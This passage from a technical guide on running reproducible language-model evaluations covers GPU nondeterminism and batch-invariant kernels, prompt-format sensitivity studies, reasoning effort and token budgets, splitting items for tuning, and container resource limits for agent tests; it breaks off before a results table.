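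Matrix multiplication takes most of the computing time. Each number in the result is a sum of products, Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ*b*ₖⱼ, and the software divides the grid of results into tiles and gives each core a tile. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, dividing a 1,024 by 1,024 grid into 128 by 128 tiles gives work to only 64 cores, too few to fill the GPU. The software then splits the sums themselves, a technique called split-K, which changes the order of addition. Small batches can also lead it to use different hardware instructions, each of which adds in its own order. Using one tile size and one instruction for every batch fixes this. It reduced speed by about 20% in Thinking Machines Lab's test, but Gond and colleagues measured a 63% reduction with the same kernels (small GPU programs) on matrices from a Llama model.

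Attention, the step in which a token draws on the tokens before it, is the hardest step to make reproducible. It adds up contributions from every earlier token, whose values are stored in a memory called the KV cache. Suppose the software works in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens arrive together, it needs four. This changes how the sum is grouped, which can change the result. Writing the new values into the cache before the calculation starts makes the layout the same in both cases.

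Long texts bring a further problem, because the software has to divide the cache among cores to keep them busy. Normally it chooses the number of pieces and cuts evenly, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 one time and eight of 125 another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each piece instead. If that size is 256, 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

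### How much the answers and scores change

To test the fix, Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. Without it, the lab got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

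Both birthplaces are correct, so a grader would have passed either. To find out whether such differences change scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Scores varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. In BF16 its score had a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations, or about 2.7 problems. Tossing a coin for each problem would produce roughly the same spread. In FP32 the standard deviation was zero.

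These are the numbers of problems it solved, out of 30, on the six configurations that used A100 chips:

| GPUs | Batch size | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 13 |
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 2 | 32 | 11 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 | 32 | 14 | 13 |

A team using four GPUs and a batch size of 16 would have reported 53%, while a team using two GPUs and a batch size of 32 would have reported 37%. FP32 gave 13 correct answers every time, slightly below the BF16 average of 13.7, so it didn't make the model better at mathematics.

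The effect is much smaller in other cases. The same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that doesn't write out long reasoning, varied by 1.71 points on AIME. Choosing a particular batch size doesn't reliably reduce the noise, since Yuan and colleagues found more of it with small batches and Fu and colleagues found more with large ones.

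### What the remedies cost

The most direct fix for someone who controls the machine is to process one request at a time. Gond and colleagues did this to get their reference answers, but it leaves most of the GPU's capacity unused and is too slow for a large test.

Calculating in FP32 makes the rounding errors much smaller but does not change the order of addition. It also roughly doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and scored the same 13 out of 30 on all six A100 configurations. Neither method guarantees identical text. On MATH500, LayerCast's score still varied by one problem between configurations, and when the team ran full FP32 on all 12 configurations, 5.8% of the answers differed somewhere.

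Batch-invariant kernels keep the rounding errors but do the arithmetic in the same order every time. SGLang, an open-source serving program like vLLM, added them within weeks of Thinking Machines Lab's article. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes 50-trial tests in which the normal mode produced as many as 18 distinct outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced just one. Because the deterministic mode is slower, LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

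Researchers have measured the slowdown in different ways, but most of the results convert to the time needed for the same amount of work:

| Remedy | Time (normal mode = 1) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant version of vLLM, Qwen3-8B | 2.1 (55 seconds against 26), then 1.6 (42 seconds) with better attention code | Thinking Machines Lab |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, Qwen3-8B | 1.2 to 1.6; average 1.34 with the two faster attention programs | LMSYS |
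| SGLang's deterministic mode, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 to 1.6 | Gond and colleagues |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, three very large models | up to 3.8 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Full FP32 | about 2 | Yuan and colleagues |

Adding 20 or 30 minutes to an hour-long test of an 8-billion-parameter model is a modest delay, but a 3.8-fold slowdown may be impractical for a test that occupies a rack of GPUs for a week.

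Two newer designs avoid most of the slow kernels. LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, generates tokens at full speed, then recalculates them in groups of a fixed size so that the check always adds numbers in the same order. If a token differs, the software discards it and everything after it, then resumes from the corrected text. This works well when few requests need repeatable answers. When every request had to be repeatable, Zhao and colleagues found LLM-42 slower than both vLLM's batch-invariant mode and their own design, CoRun. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries while generating answers. It handled 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's mode. CoRun suits automated tests, which can keep hundreds of requests running at once, but it wastes computation when only a few are active.

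### Gaps in the deterministic modes

By late 2026, a tester could turn on batch invariance in vLLM with a single setting. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta but lists dozens of models on which it has passed tests, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Some of these modes are not fully deterministic, despite the label. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether the logits matched to the last bit when they varied four things: the other requests in the batch, how the server split a long prompt, whether it read a piece of text or generated it, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request. They made 784 comparisons for each model and mode. Several modes appear twice below because the attention step can use either of two programs, FlashAttention 3 or Triton.

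| Software and mode | Matches, Llama 3.1 8B | Matches, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, normal | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

All four deterministic set-ups failed on Gemma 3, even in the comparisons that changed only the batch. One cause is that some of Gemma's layers use only a limited stretch of the preceding text. In FlashAttention 3, the longest text in the batch determines whether that limit is applied, which affects how the work is divided. A mismatch in the last bit often leaves the chosen token unchanged, so these counts overstate how often a reader would notice a difference. Gemma 3 is also absent from vLLM's list of tested models, so it is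 worth checking the list before relying on the mode.

Qin and colleagues' program, Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof that its logits depend only on the text so far, given a fixed model and set-up. The proof assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly. Vosti runs on a single GPU and is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. The proof also doesn't show that the answers are right, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, a program that always returned zeros would be deterministic too.

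Testers can run a small version of this check themselves. Zhao and colleagues sent 32 prompts first one at a time and then all together, and compared both the tokens and their exact probabilities. They generated at most eight tokens per prompt, which was enough because comparing probabilities reveals a rounding difference long before it changes a word. Eight tokens would have been far too few if they had compared only the text, since the Feynman answers agreed for 102 tokens.

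### Averaging, and the case against a single fixed answer

Averaging over many runs requires no special software. Yuan and colleagues also ran the DeepSeek model on AIME at a temperature of 0.7, in BF16, on the six A100 configurations. The standard deviation between configurations was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 runs on each and 0.4 when they averaged 64, compared with 5.4 for single greedy runs on the same machines. Averaging takes 16 or 64 times as much computing as a single run, far more than any deterministic mode requires. The researchers still recommend it when enough computing is available, and FP32 when only one greedy run is possible.

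The extra computing also gives a better estimate of how often the model succeeds, which is what most tests are meant to measure. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that deterministic inference "picks out one fragile path" and treats it as though it were the whole model. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time with random sampling will either solve it every time or fail every time in a deterministic test. Repeating that test gives a standard deviation of zero, which may look like certainty but doesn't show how the model would have done with a different draw.

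Testing at temperature zero (greedy decoding) can give a reproducible score that understates what a model can do. In Yuan and colleagues' FP32 tests, greedy decoding scored 43.3% on AIME on every A100 configuration, while the averages of 64 sampled runs were between 53.4% and 55.6%. AIME had only 30 problems, so chance could explain some of the gap, but greedy decoding also scored lower on MATH500, where chance matters much less (about 87%, against about 91% for sampling). Greedy decoding itself probably holds this model back, since always taking the most probable token can make a model repeat itself, as *The Token Not Taken* notes.

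This objection applies to testing a single greedy answer, which deterministic software doesn't require. SGLang and vLLM both let the tester set a seed for each request at temperatures above zero. A tester who uses 64 different seeds gets 64 different answers, and can replay any of them later on the same set-up to inspect it. Their average score describes the model's usual performance.

Exact repetition is most useful for finding out what a deliberate change did. Fang and colleagues ran LLaDA, a diffusion model, at several levels of numerical precision on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.06 points across these settings, but two settings disagreed on about 0.9% of the questions on average. Because their runs repeated exactly when nothing changed, they could attribute those disagreements to the precision. On an ordinary server, some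 of those answers might have changed even at the same precision. Debugging and incident audits depend on exact repetition for the same reason.

### Where determinism stops

None of this carries over automatically to another machine. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may give a different result, even though each repeats its own result exactly. CoRun and Vosti limit their guarantees in the same way. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes kernels that remove one of these restrictions. They add partial results two at a time in a fixed tree, so the total is the same however many GPUs share the work. A second team with a different type of chip still can't expect identical text, so it should compare scores instead. The first team should include the type and number of its chips in its record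 of the set-up.

Users of commercial interfaces usually can't get exactly repeatable answers, because they control neither the batch nor the kernels. Providers have little reason to offer them while doing so slows down everyone else. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, the server produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. LLM-42 reached 911 in the same situation, so a provider could one day sell repeatable answers as an option without slowing other customers much.

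For now, setting the temperature to zero on a commercial service reduces variation in the answers by an unknown amount. Variation affects agents more than single answers because each step an agent takes builds on the last. Before the main run, testers can check for variation by sending a few of the longer test questions 20 times each and counting the distinct answers. If a question gets several, a single pass through the test gives only one sample from a range of possible scores, whatever the temperature setting, and the tester should report it that way.

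## Choosing the prompt and the effort allowed

After choosing the model and server, a tester has to decide what text to put around each question and how much effort to allow the model. Two tests with the same name and questions can still differ in the surrounding text and the effort allowed.

### One question in three formats

GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, comes with fixed questions and answer options, so there is little left to vary. Even so, Epoch AI found that popular testing libraries all present it differently. Here is Ana's pencil question, turned into multiple choice, as three of those libraries would put it to a model:

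| Library | What the model reads | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | What is the correct answer to this question: Ana buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many does she have left? Choices: (A) 22 (B) 29 (C) 36 (D) 43 Let's think step by step: | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | (Instructions to think step by step and to finish with a line such as "Answer: B") Ana buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many does she have left? A) 22 B) 29 C) 36 D) 43 | 0.5 |
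| OpenAI's gpt-oss script | Ana buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many does she have left? (A) 22 (B) 29 (C) 36 (D) 43 Express your final answer as the corresponding option 'A', 'B', 'C', or 'D'. | 1.0 |

A person would give the same answer to all three, but a language model's answer may change with several features of the text.

The wording of a prompt can change a model's score. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 how often the word "mango" appeared in lists of mangoes and peaches. On 15-item lists, GPT-4 was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% when it came after. With 500 trials of each wording, chance would shift each figure by only three or four points in either direction. On 20-item lists, replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" also cut accuracy from 48.2% to 29.6%.

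GPT-4 is an old model, but the statistical mistake Ball and colleagues described, the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, is still common. A tester who tries many lists with one wording of the prompt, then reports how well the model "counts", has assumed that the wording makes no difference. The usual error bar covers only the choice of lists, so it is a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

The order of the options matters if a model favours one position when unsure. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and picks A for the rest. If the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, it scores 70%. If only one right answer in ten is at A, it scores 64%. Shuffling the options removes the advantage, but the tester needs to save the shuffled order so that others can reuse it. The labels can matter too. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case on ARC-Challenge,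 a school science test, where changing the labels from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models.

Worked examples in the prompt can also change the score. In Verma's experiment, reordering five of them moved a small model's score by 34 points. The required answer format matters too. A model that solves a problem but ends with "She has 29 left" instead of the required "Answer: B" gets zero under a strict extraction rule. The score then partly measures how well the model follows formatting instructions.

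In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and separators, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points on LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model. This is the most famous figure on prompt sensitivity, but it was their most extreme result and the model is now several generations old, so it is a poor guide to what a tester will see today.

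### Newer models

Epoch AI's test of gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond is closer to current practice. Scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures, which was no wider than the spread between repeated runs. Six points is about 12 of the test's 198 questions, and the differences weren't statistically significant. A test this small could easily miss an effect of two or three points. Epoch AI thinks the prompt now usually matters little for reasoning models on simple tests like this one, but can still matter a lot for agents.

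*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects with a wider set of changes. It altered the questions in eight popular tests in ways meant to preserve their meaning: typos and odd spacing, stray characters around the prompt, added text such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrases. An AI judge, with three expert annotators checking the riskiest kinds of change, found that 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information. The table shows how many points some of the models lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests.

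| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The typo column is the most consistent but probably the least relevant to reproducing a score, because nobody adds typos to a test by accident. It helps predict how a model will handle prompts from hurried users. Stray characters and paraphrases are more like the differences between templates written by two teams, and they lowered the two commercial models' scores by 0.4 to 5.7 points. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning. But letting Claude reason before answering made it only slightly more robust, though it did raise accuracy. Its average loss from three kinds of word-level change fell from 2.79 points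 to 2.38.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into a part that comes from the items and a part that comes from the prompt. If *y*ᵢ is the share of versions of item *i* that the model gets right, then

total variance = variance of *y*ᵢ across items + average of *y*ᵢ(1 − *y*ᵢ)

The second term is zero when every version of an item gets the same result. Suppose a test has 100 items, and the model always gets 60 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right in half of their versions. The total variance is 0.21, and the prompt part is 0.05, or 24%. Romanou and colleagues found that the prompt's share was somewhat more than a quarter for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. They ran each version only once, so these shares include the run-to-run noise described in the previous section and are upper bounds on the prompt's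 effect.

Adding a single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) reworded MMLU for 23 models and found almost no effect on rankings. The two results are compatible because the first counts a swap in any of the six models' 15 pairs as a changed ranking, whereas Kostić and colleagues measured agreement across all 253 pairs of their models. Those models' scores ran from 13% to 86%, and only two or three pairs changed places. Models with close scores may swap places even when those with very different scores stay in order. Rankings held up less well on a reading test and a test of clinical guidelines.

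When Kostić and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 when they rearranged the sentences. One of their examples suggests that the synonym figure is too high. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more than others for survival. The right answer is "Hierarchy of needs", which the synonym version changed to "Ladder of necessities". A student who had learned the theory by name would find the new version harder. The rewriting model had instructions to keep technical terms but didn't always follow them. Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, as we would expect if they had known more of the proper terms, but small models near the bottom of the scale also had less accuracy to lose.

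### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua and colleagues argue that rigid scoring produces much of the reported sensitivity. They ran seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six tests, with 12 prompt templates for each. They compared the usual automatic scoring with an AI judge, which received the question, the right answer and the model's response, and assessed whether the response matched the answer.

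Multiple-choice tests usually used log-likelihood scoring, in which the harness looks up the probability that the model gives to each option as the next piece of text and picks the most probable one. The model never writes an answer. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. Rankings also became steadier. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

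Hua and colleagues also scored MATH, a set of competition problems, with a rule-based grader that recognises equivalent expressions. Rankings were as stable with this grader as with the judge (0.96 for both). Careful scoring of any kind seems to remove most of the problem.

However, switching from log-likelihood scoring to the AI judge changed both how answers were graded and whether the models wrote a response. Some of the stability may come from letting the models answer in their own words. On GPQA-Diamond, the same switch raised the correlation for the four open models only from 0.15 to 0.50. The correlation for all seven models was 0.90, but adding three much stronger models makes any ranking look steadier.

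Human graders marked the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. So for nearly half of the GPQA questions, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template, and rigid scoring can't be the reason because people did the marking. Agreement across 12 templates is a strict standard. If each template flipped the verdict on 5% of questions at random, only 54% of questions would keep the same verdict under all 12. Such flips mostly cancel out in the average, so the overall score barely moves, but they matter to anyone who wants to know whether a model can answer a particular question, such as one on a dangerous topic.

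Hua and colleagues also varied only the instructions, labels and layout, not the questions themselves. Their result is good evidence that a tester should fix the scoring before the template. It doesn't explain the losses that Romanou and colleagues found when they reworded questions for GPT-5, or the counting results, where the right answer was a single number.

### One prompt, the best prompt or many

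Using one fixed prompt for every model is cheap, and another team can copy it exactly. The drawback is that the chosen wording may suit some models better than others. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, describe the result on item *i* as

result = *θ*ᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + *ε*ᵢ

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's accuracy averaged over all natural wordings of the question, *s*(*x*ᵢ) is the effect of the wording *x*ᵢ that the test happens to use, and *ε*ᵢ is random error. Running the test again averages out the random error but leaves the effect of the wording untouched.

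Researchers estimated the effect of a test's original wording by comparing the score it gave with the average score over many rewordings. In 38 of 56 combinations of a small open model and a task, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 points in either direction. No single correction would work for every model. On a task about rhyming words, the original wording made a Llama model look worse than it was and made a Qwen and a Gemma model look better. On a film-recommendation task, the score of GPT-4.1-mini, a larger model, was off by up to 8 points.

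A tester can instead look for the best prompt for each model. This comes closer to what a skilled user would get out of the model, but it takes more work. Reporting the best of many attempts also inflates the score unless the tester takes precautions.

The remaining possibility is to average over a random sample of prompts. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, give a procedure for deciding how many:

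1. Choose the largest acceptable error and the acceptable chance of exceeding it. They suggest one percentage point and 10%.
2. List the features of the prompt that can vary without changing the meaning. For multiple-choice tests, they vary the wording of the instructions, the order of the options, the labels (letters, numbers or Roman numerals) and the separators between options.
3. Run one fairly cheap reference model with a large number of random prompts (they used 100), and treat its average score as the truth. Then draw random subsets of one prompt, two prompts, three prompts and so on, and see how far the averages of the subsets stray from it. The number to use is the smallest at which 95% of the subsets fall within the acceptable error.
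4. Run every model with that many random prompts, and report the median score and the range of the middle half.

The procedure applies the same check to the variance of the scores as well as to the average. For the average alone, there is a rough shortcut. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of *σ* points, and the acceptable error is one point, the number of prompts needed is about

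*n* ≈ (1.96*σ*)²

In Hua and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1's scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of about one point with the AI judge, so four prompts would be enough. For Gemma 2 with log-likelihood scoring, the standard deviation was 28 points, and the formula gives about 3,000 prompts. Running a test that many times is impractical, so it is far better to change the scoring first.

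Each extra prompt requires another pass through the test, and the reference model must complete a hundred passes before the main evaluation starts. Lior and colleagues spent $420 on Llama 3.3 70B, their reference model, and between $60 and $100 on each of the other four large models. They found that the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which they ran on a single graphics card, gives a safe upper estimate of the number of prompts needed for the 70B version, so the preparation can cost less. Their results also show that comparing similar models with one prompt is risky, because the models' score ranges often overlapped so much that a tester could have picked a prompt to support almost any ranking.

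### How hard the model may work

The amount of effort a tester allows can affect results more than the wording of the prompt. Besides improving the prompt, testers can elicit better performance by giving the model tools, generating several answers and picking the best, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

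Reasoning effort, which controls how much working a model writes before it answers, is the simplest setting to change. More effort usually raises scores and costs, especially in advanced mathematics, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report it beside the result. The names of the levels aren't comparable between companies. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study at AISI by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), set Anthropic's models to "xhigh" and OpenAI's to "high" and treated both as high effort.

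For agents, the total token budget often matters more. It covers everything the model reads and writes during one attempt, which may include hundreds of commands and their results. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests with a cap of 50 million tokens, run alongside similar tests by the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released since November 2025 could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow, while older models gained less.

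AISI found that success rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* log₂(budget)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Gaining another 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens. Gains can't continue at this rate forever, since a success rate can't exceed 100%, but AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that they had not levelled off at the largest budgets tested on two simulated networks.

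AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token budget can change a widely quoted measure, the time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in skilled human time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from it. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it probably extends beyond the longest task the models attempted. When AISI reported time horizons at the smaller budget, the longest task in its set took a person 12 hours.

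A larger token budget improves performance on only some tests. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on two software engineering tests improved by about 25%. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that a larger budget helps where an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code, and does little where feedback is weak or missing.

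The number of attempts changes the meaning of the score. If a model solves a task on 20% of attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, or 67% for five attempts. The higher figure applies only to a user who can try five times and recognise a success.

A tester may also let the model submit more than once within a single attempt. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions and compared telling the model whether each answer was right with telling it only that the answer had been saved. They ran six models on five tests under both conditions, with five attempts at each task, and stopped an attempt if three submissions in a row meant the same thing. Repeated submission improved scores on all five tests. Being told whether the answer was right helped most on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very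 hard academic questions.

Whether to give that feedback depends on what the test is supposed to represent. An attacker usually finds out whether a break-in worked, so feedback is realistic in a cyber test. A patient asking for a diagnosis can't tell the model that its first three guesses were wrong. On multiple-choice questions, feedback would make the test meaningless, because any model could reach 100% by working through the options. (McFadyen and colleagues left the multiple-choice questions out of Humanity's Last Exam.)

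An agent's score also depends on its scaffold. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, another software engineering test, changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Those differences are large for model comparisons, though much smaller than GPT-4 Turbo's gain from the Naptime scaffold.

### Choosing a budget

A single run with a large budget is affordable, but the cost adds up over a whole test. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, making five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the number in the cyber set in McFadyen and colleagues' study, would cost about $3,550 per model.

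Irregular proposes choosing the limit with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at a task. With a limit of $2 per attempt, one succeeds, so a success costs $40. With a limit of $10, eight succeed at an average cost of $8 per attempt, so a success costs $20. With a limit of $50, only one more succeeds and the other 11 use the full $50, so a success might cost $70. The tester would therefore choose the $10 limit.

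That limit makes sense for someone who wants to know what an attack would cost an ordinary criminal. It could be too low for someone who wants to know whether a well-funded state could succeed at all, because the ninth success would never appear. In that case, it is better to plot the score against the budget and see whether the curve is still rising at the end. If it is, the score is only a lower bound. The plot needs no extra runs, since a tester who records when each success happened can calculate the score at every smaller budget from the same data. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve for this reason.

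### Two ideas of a fair comparison

Two models can be compared with the same prompt, tools and budget, or with each model given the conditions in which it does its best. Both comparisons seem fair, but they are different tests and can have different winners.

Suppose an older model succeeds on 40% of tasks with a limit of one million tokens and 45% with 50 million, while a newer model succeeds on 38% and 65% at the same limits. A test that gives both models one million tokens ranks the older model higher. That ranking is correct for deciding which model to buy for short, cheap jobs, but it would badly mislead anyone trying to find out which model could do more damage.

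AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens when it measured their time horizons, so that results would stay comparable over time. The cap held the models back, as AISI knew, so the measured time horizons are underestimates. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI said that without the cap, success rates were so high that it couldn't calculate time horizons.

Identical settings have the advantage that another team can copy them. But a shared prompt is rarely neutral, because whoever wrote it was looking at a particular model's output. McFadyen and colleagues point out that even a well-matched comparison may not show what a model can do.

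Equally good elicitation suits claims about capability better, but it is much harder to verify. A developer may spend weeks tuning the set-up for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, then describe both as best efforts. Testers can at least put the same work into each model by trying the same number of prompts and scaffolds, setting the same spending limit, and recording every attempt.

Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, for comparing models, and a leading product, such as Claude Code, for finding out what the best systems can do. The International Network makes a similar distinction. Grading should always be the same for every model, but how closely the prompts and settings should match depends on the purpose of the test. If the budget allows, a tester can run both versions and publish both scores, and the gap between them will show how much the standard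 set-up lowered each model's score.

### Tuning on separate items

Whoever adjusts the prompt or scaffold to suit a model must do so on different items from those that produce the final score. Otherwise, some of the improvement will come from fitting the quirks of those items. The International Network describes the failure to separate them as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the test into three sets with no items in common:

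- an exploratory set of about two to five items, for trying things by hand and reading the responses;
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts, settings and tools;
- an evaluation set of 20–30% of the items, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

Testers should record how they divided the items, then log each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the score, including changes that didn't help. Without that log, a second team can copy the final prompt but can't judge whether the testers tuned the prompt more for one model than for another.

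On a small test, the split is costly. Take GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions. With three for exploration and three quarters of the rest for tuning, 49 remain for the final score. For a model that gets 77% right, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 49) = 0.06

so the 95% margin is about 12 points either way, compared with 6 points for the full test. A gain of five points from better prompting would be lost in the noise. For a set of 71 cyber tasks, the same split leaves 17, each worth about six points. Tuning would cost far more than the final test: trying ten scaffolds once on each of the 51 tuning tasks, at $10 per run, comes to $5,100, against $170 for one pass through the evaluation set.

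The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a few hundred are plenty for choosing between a handful of prompts, leaving the rest for the score. On a small test, a tester comparing only two or three prompts could reverse the proportions, at the risk of picking the wrong prompt.

Another way to save items is to rotate them. The tester divides the test into four parts, tunes on three, scores the fourth, and repeats this until every part has been scored. Every item then counts towards the final score, and no item is scored with a prompt it influenced. This takes four rounds of tuning and may produce four different prompts, so the result describes the tuning method more than any one prompt. The tester must also start each round afresh, which is easy for an automatic prompt optimiser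 but nearly impossible for a person who has already read the questions. When people do the tuning, it is safer to practise on a similar public test and keep all of the small test for the final score.

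## Fixing the environment in which an agent works

Unlike a multiple-choice question, an agent's task depends on the computer the tester supplies, because the agent uses it to write files, install software, run programs and read error messages. If the computer has too little memory or a download link is dead, the agent can fail a task it is capable of doing.

Much of the evidence on fixing an agent's environment comes from Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents do tasks by typing commands. As Epoch AI explains, each task is a folder containing an instruction, an environment and a test script. The agent works until it decides it has finished or runs out of time, and the script then checks the result. The task's author also supplies a reference solution, which shows that the task is possible.

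### Containers and their limits

The environment is usually a container, an isolated workspace that has its own files and programs but shares a machine with many others. Each container starts from an image, a saved copy of those files. The tester deletes the container after each attempt so that leftovers can't affect the next one.

An image fixes the files but not how much of the machine the container may use. The software that runs containers takes two numbers for memory, a guaranteed allocation that it reserves for the container and a hard limit at which it kills the container.

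Suppose a task's author lists 2 GB of memory, and an agent's program normally uses 1.6 GB but needs 2.3 GB for a second while it loads a file. If the guaranteed memory and the hard limit are both 2 GB, the attempt fails at that moment. If the guarantee is 2 GB but the hard limit is 6 GB, the program keeps running as long as the machine has memory to spare. That can depend on how many other containers are running, so testers should record that number too.

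A timeout stops the agent after a fixed amount of wall-clock time. In 15 minutes, a model can write 54,000 tokens at 60 tokens per second but only 27,000 at 30. Anything that slows the model, such as a busy host or the deterministic serving modes described earlier, can therefore lower the agent's score. A token limit avoids this problem because it allows the same number of tokens at any speed.

### Six settings for the same test

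Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, measured the effect of these limits. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. Anthropic's cluster used each task's listed resources as both the guarantee and the hard limit, while the leaderboard's hosting service let containers temporarily exceed them. The task specifications didn't settle which was right, because they gave a single number and the software needs separate ones for the guarantee and the limit.

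Anthropic then ran the test under six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It gives these results for the two ends of the range and the turning point between them:

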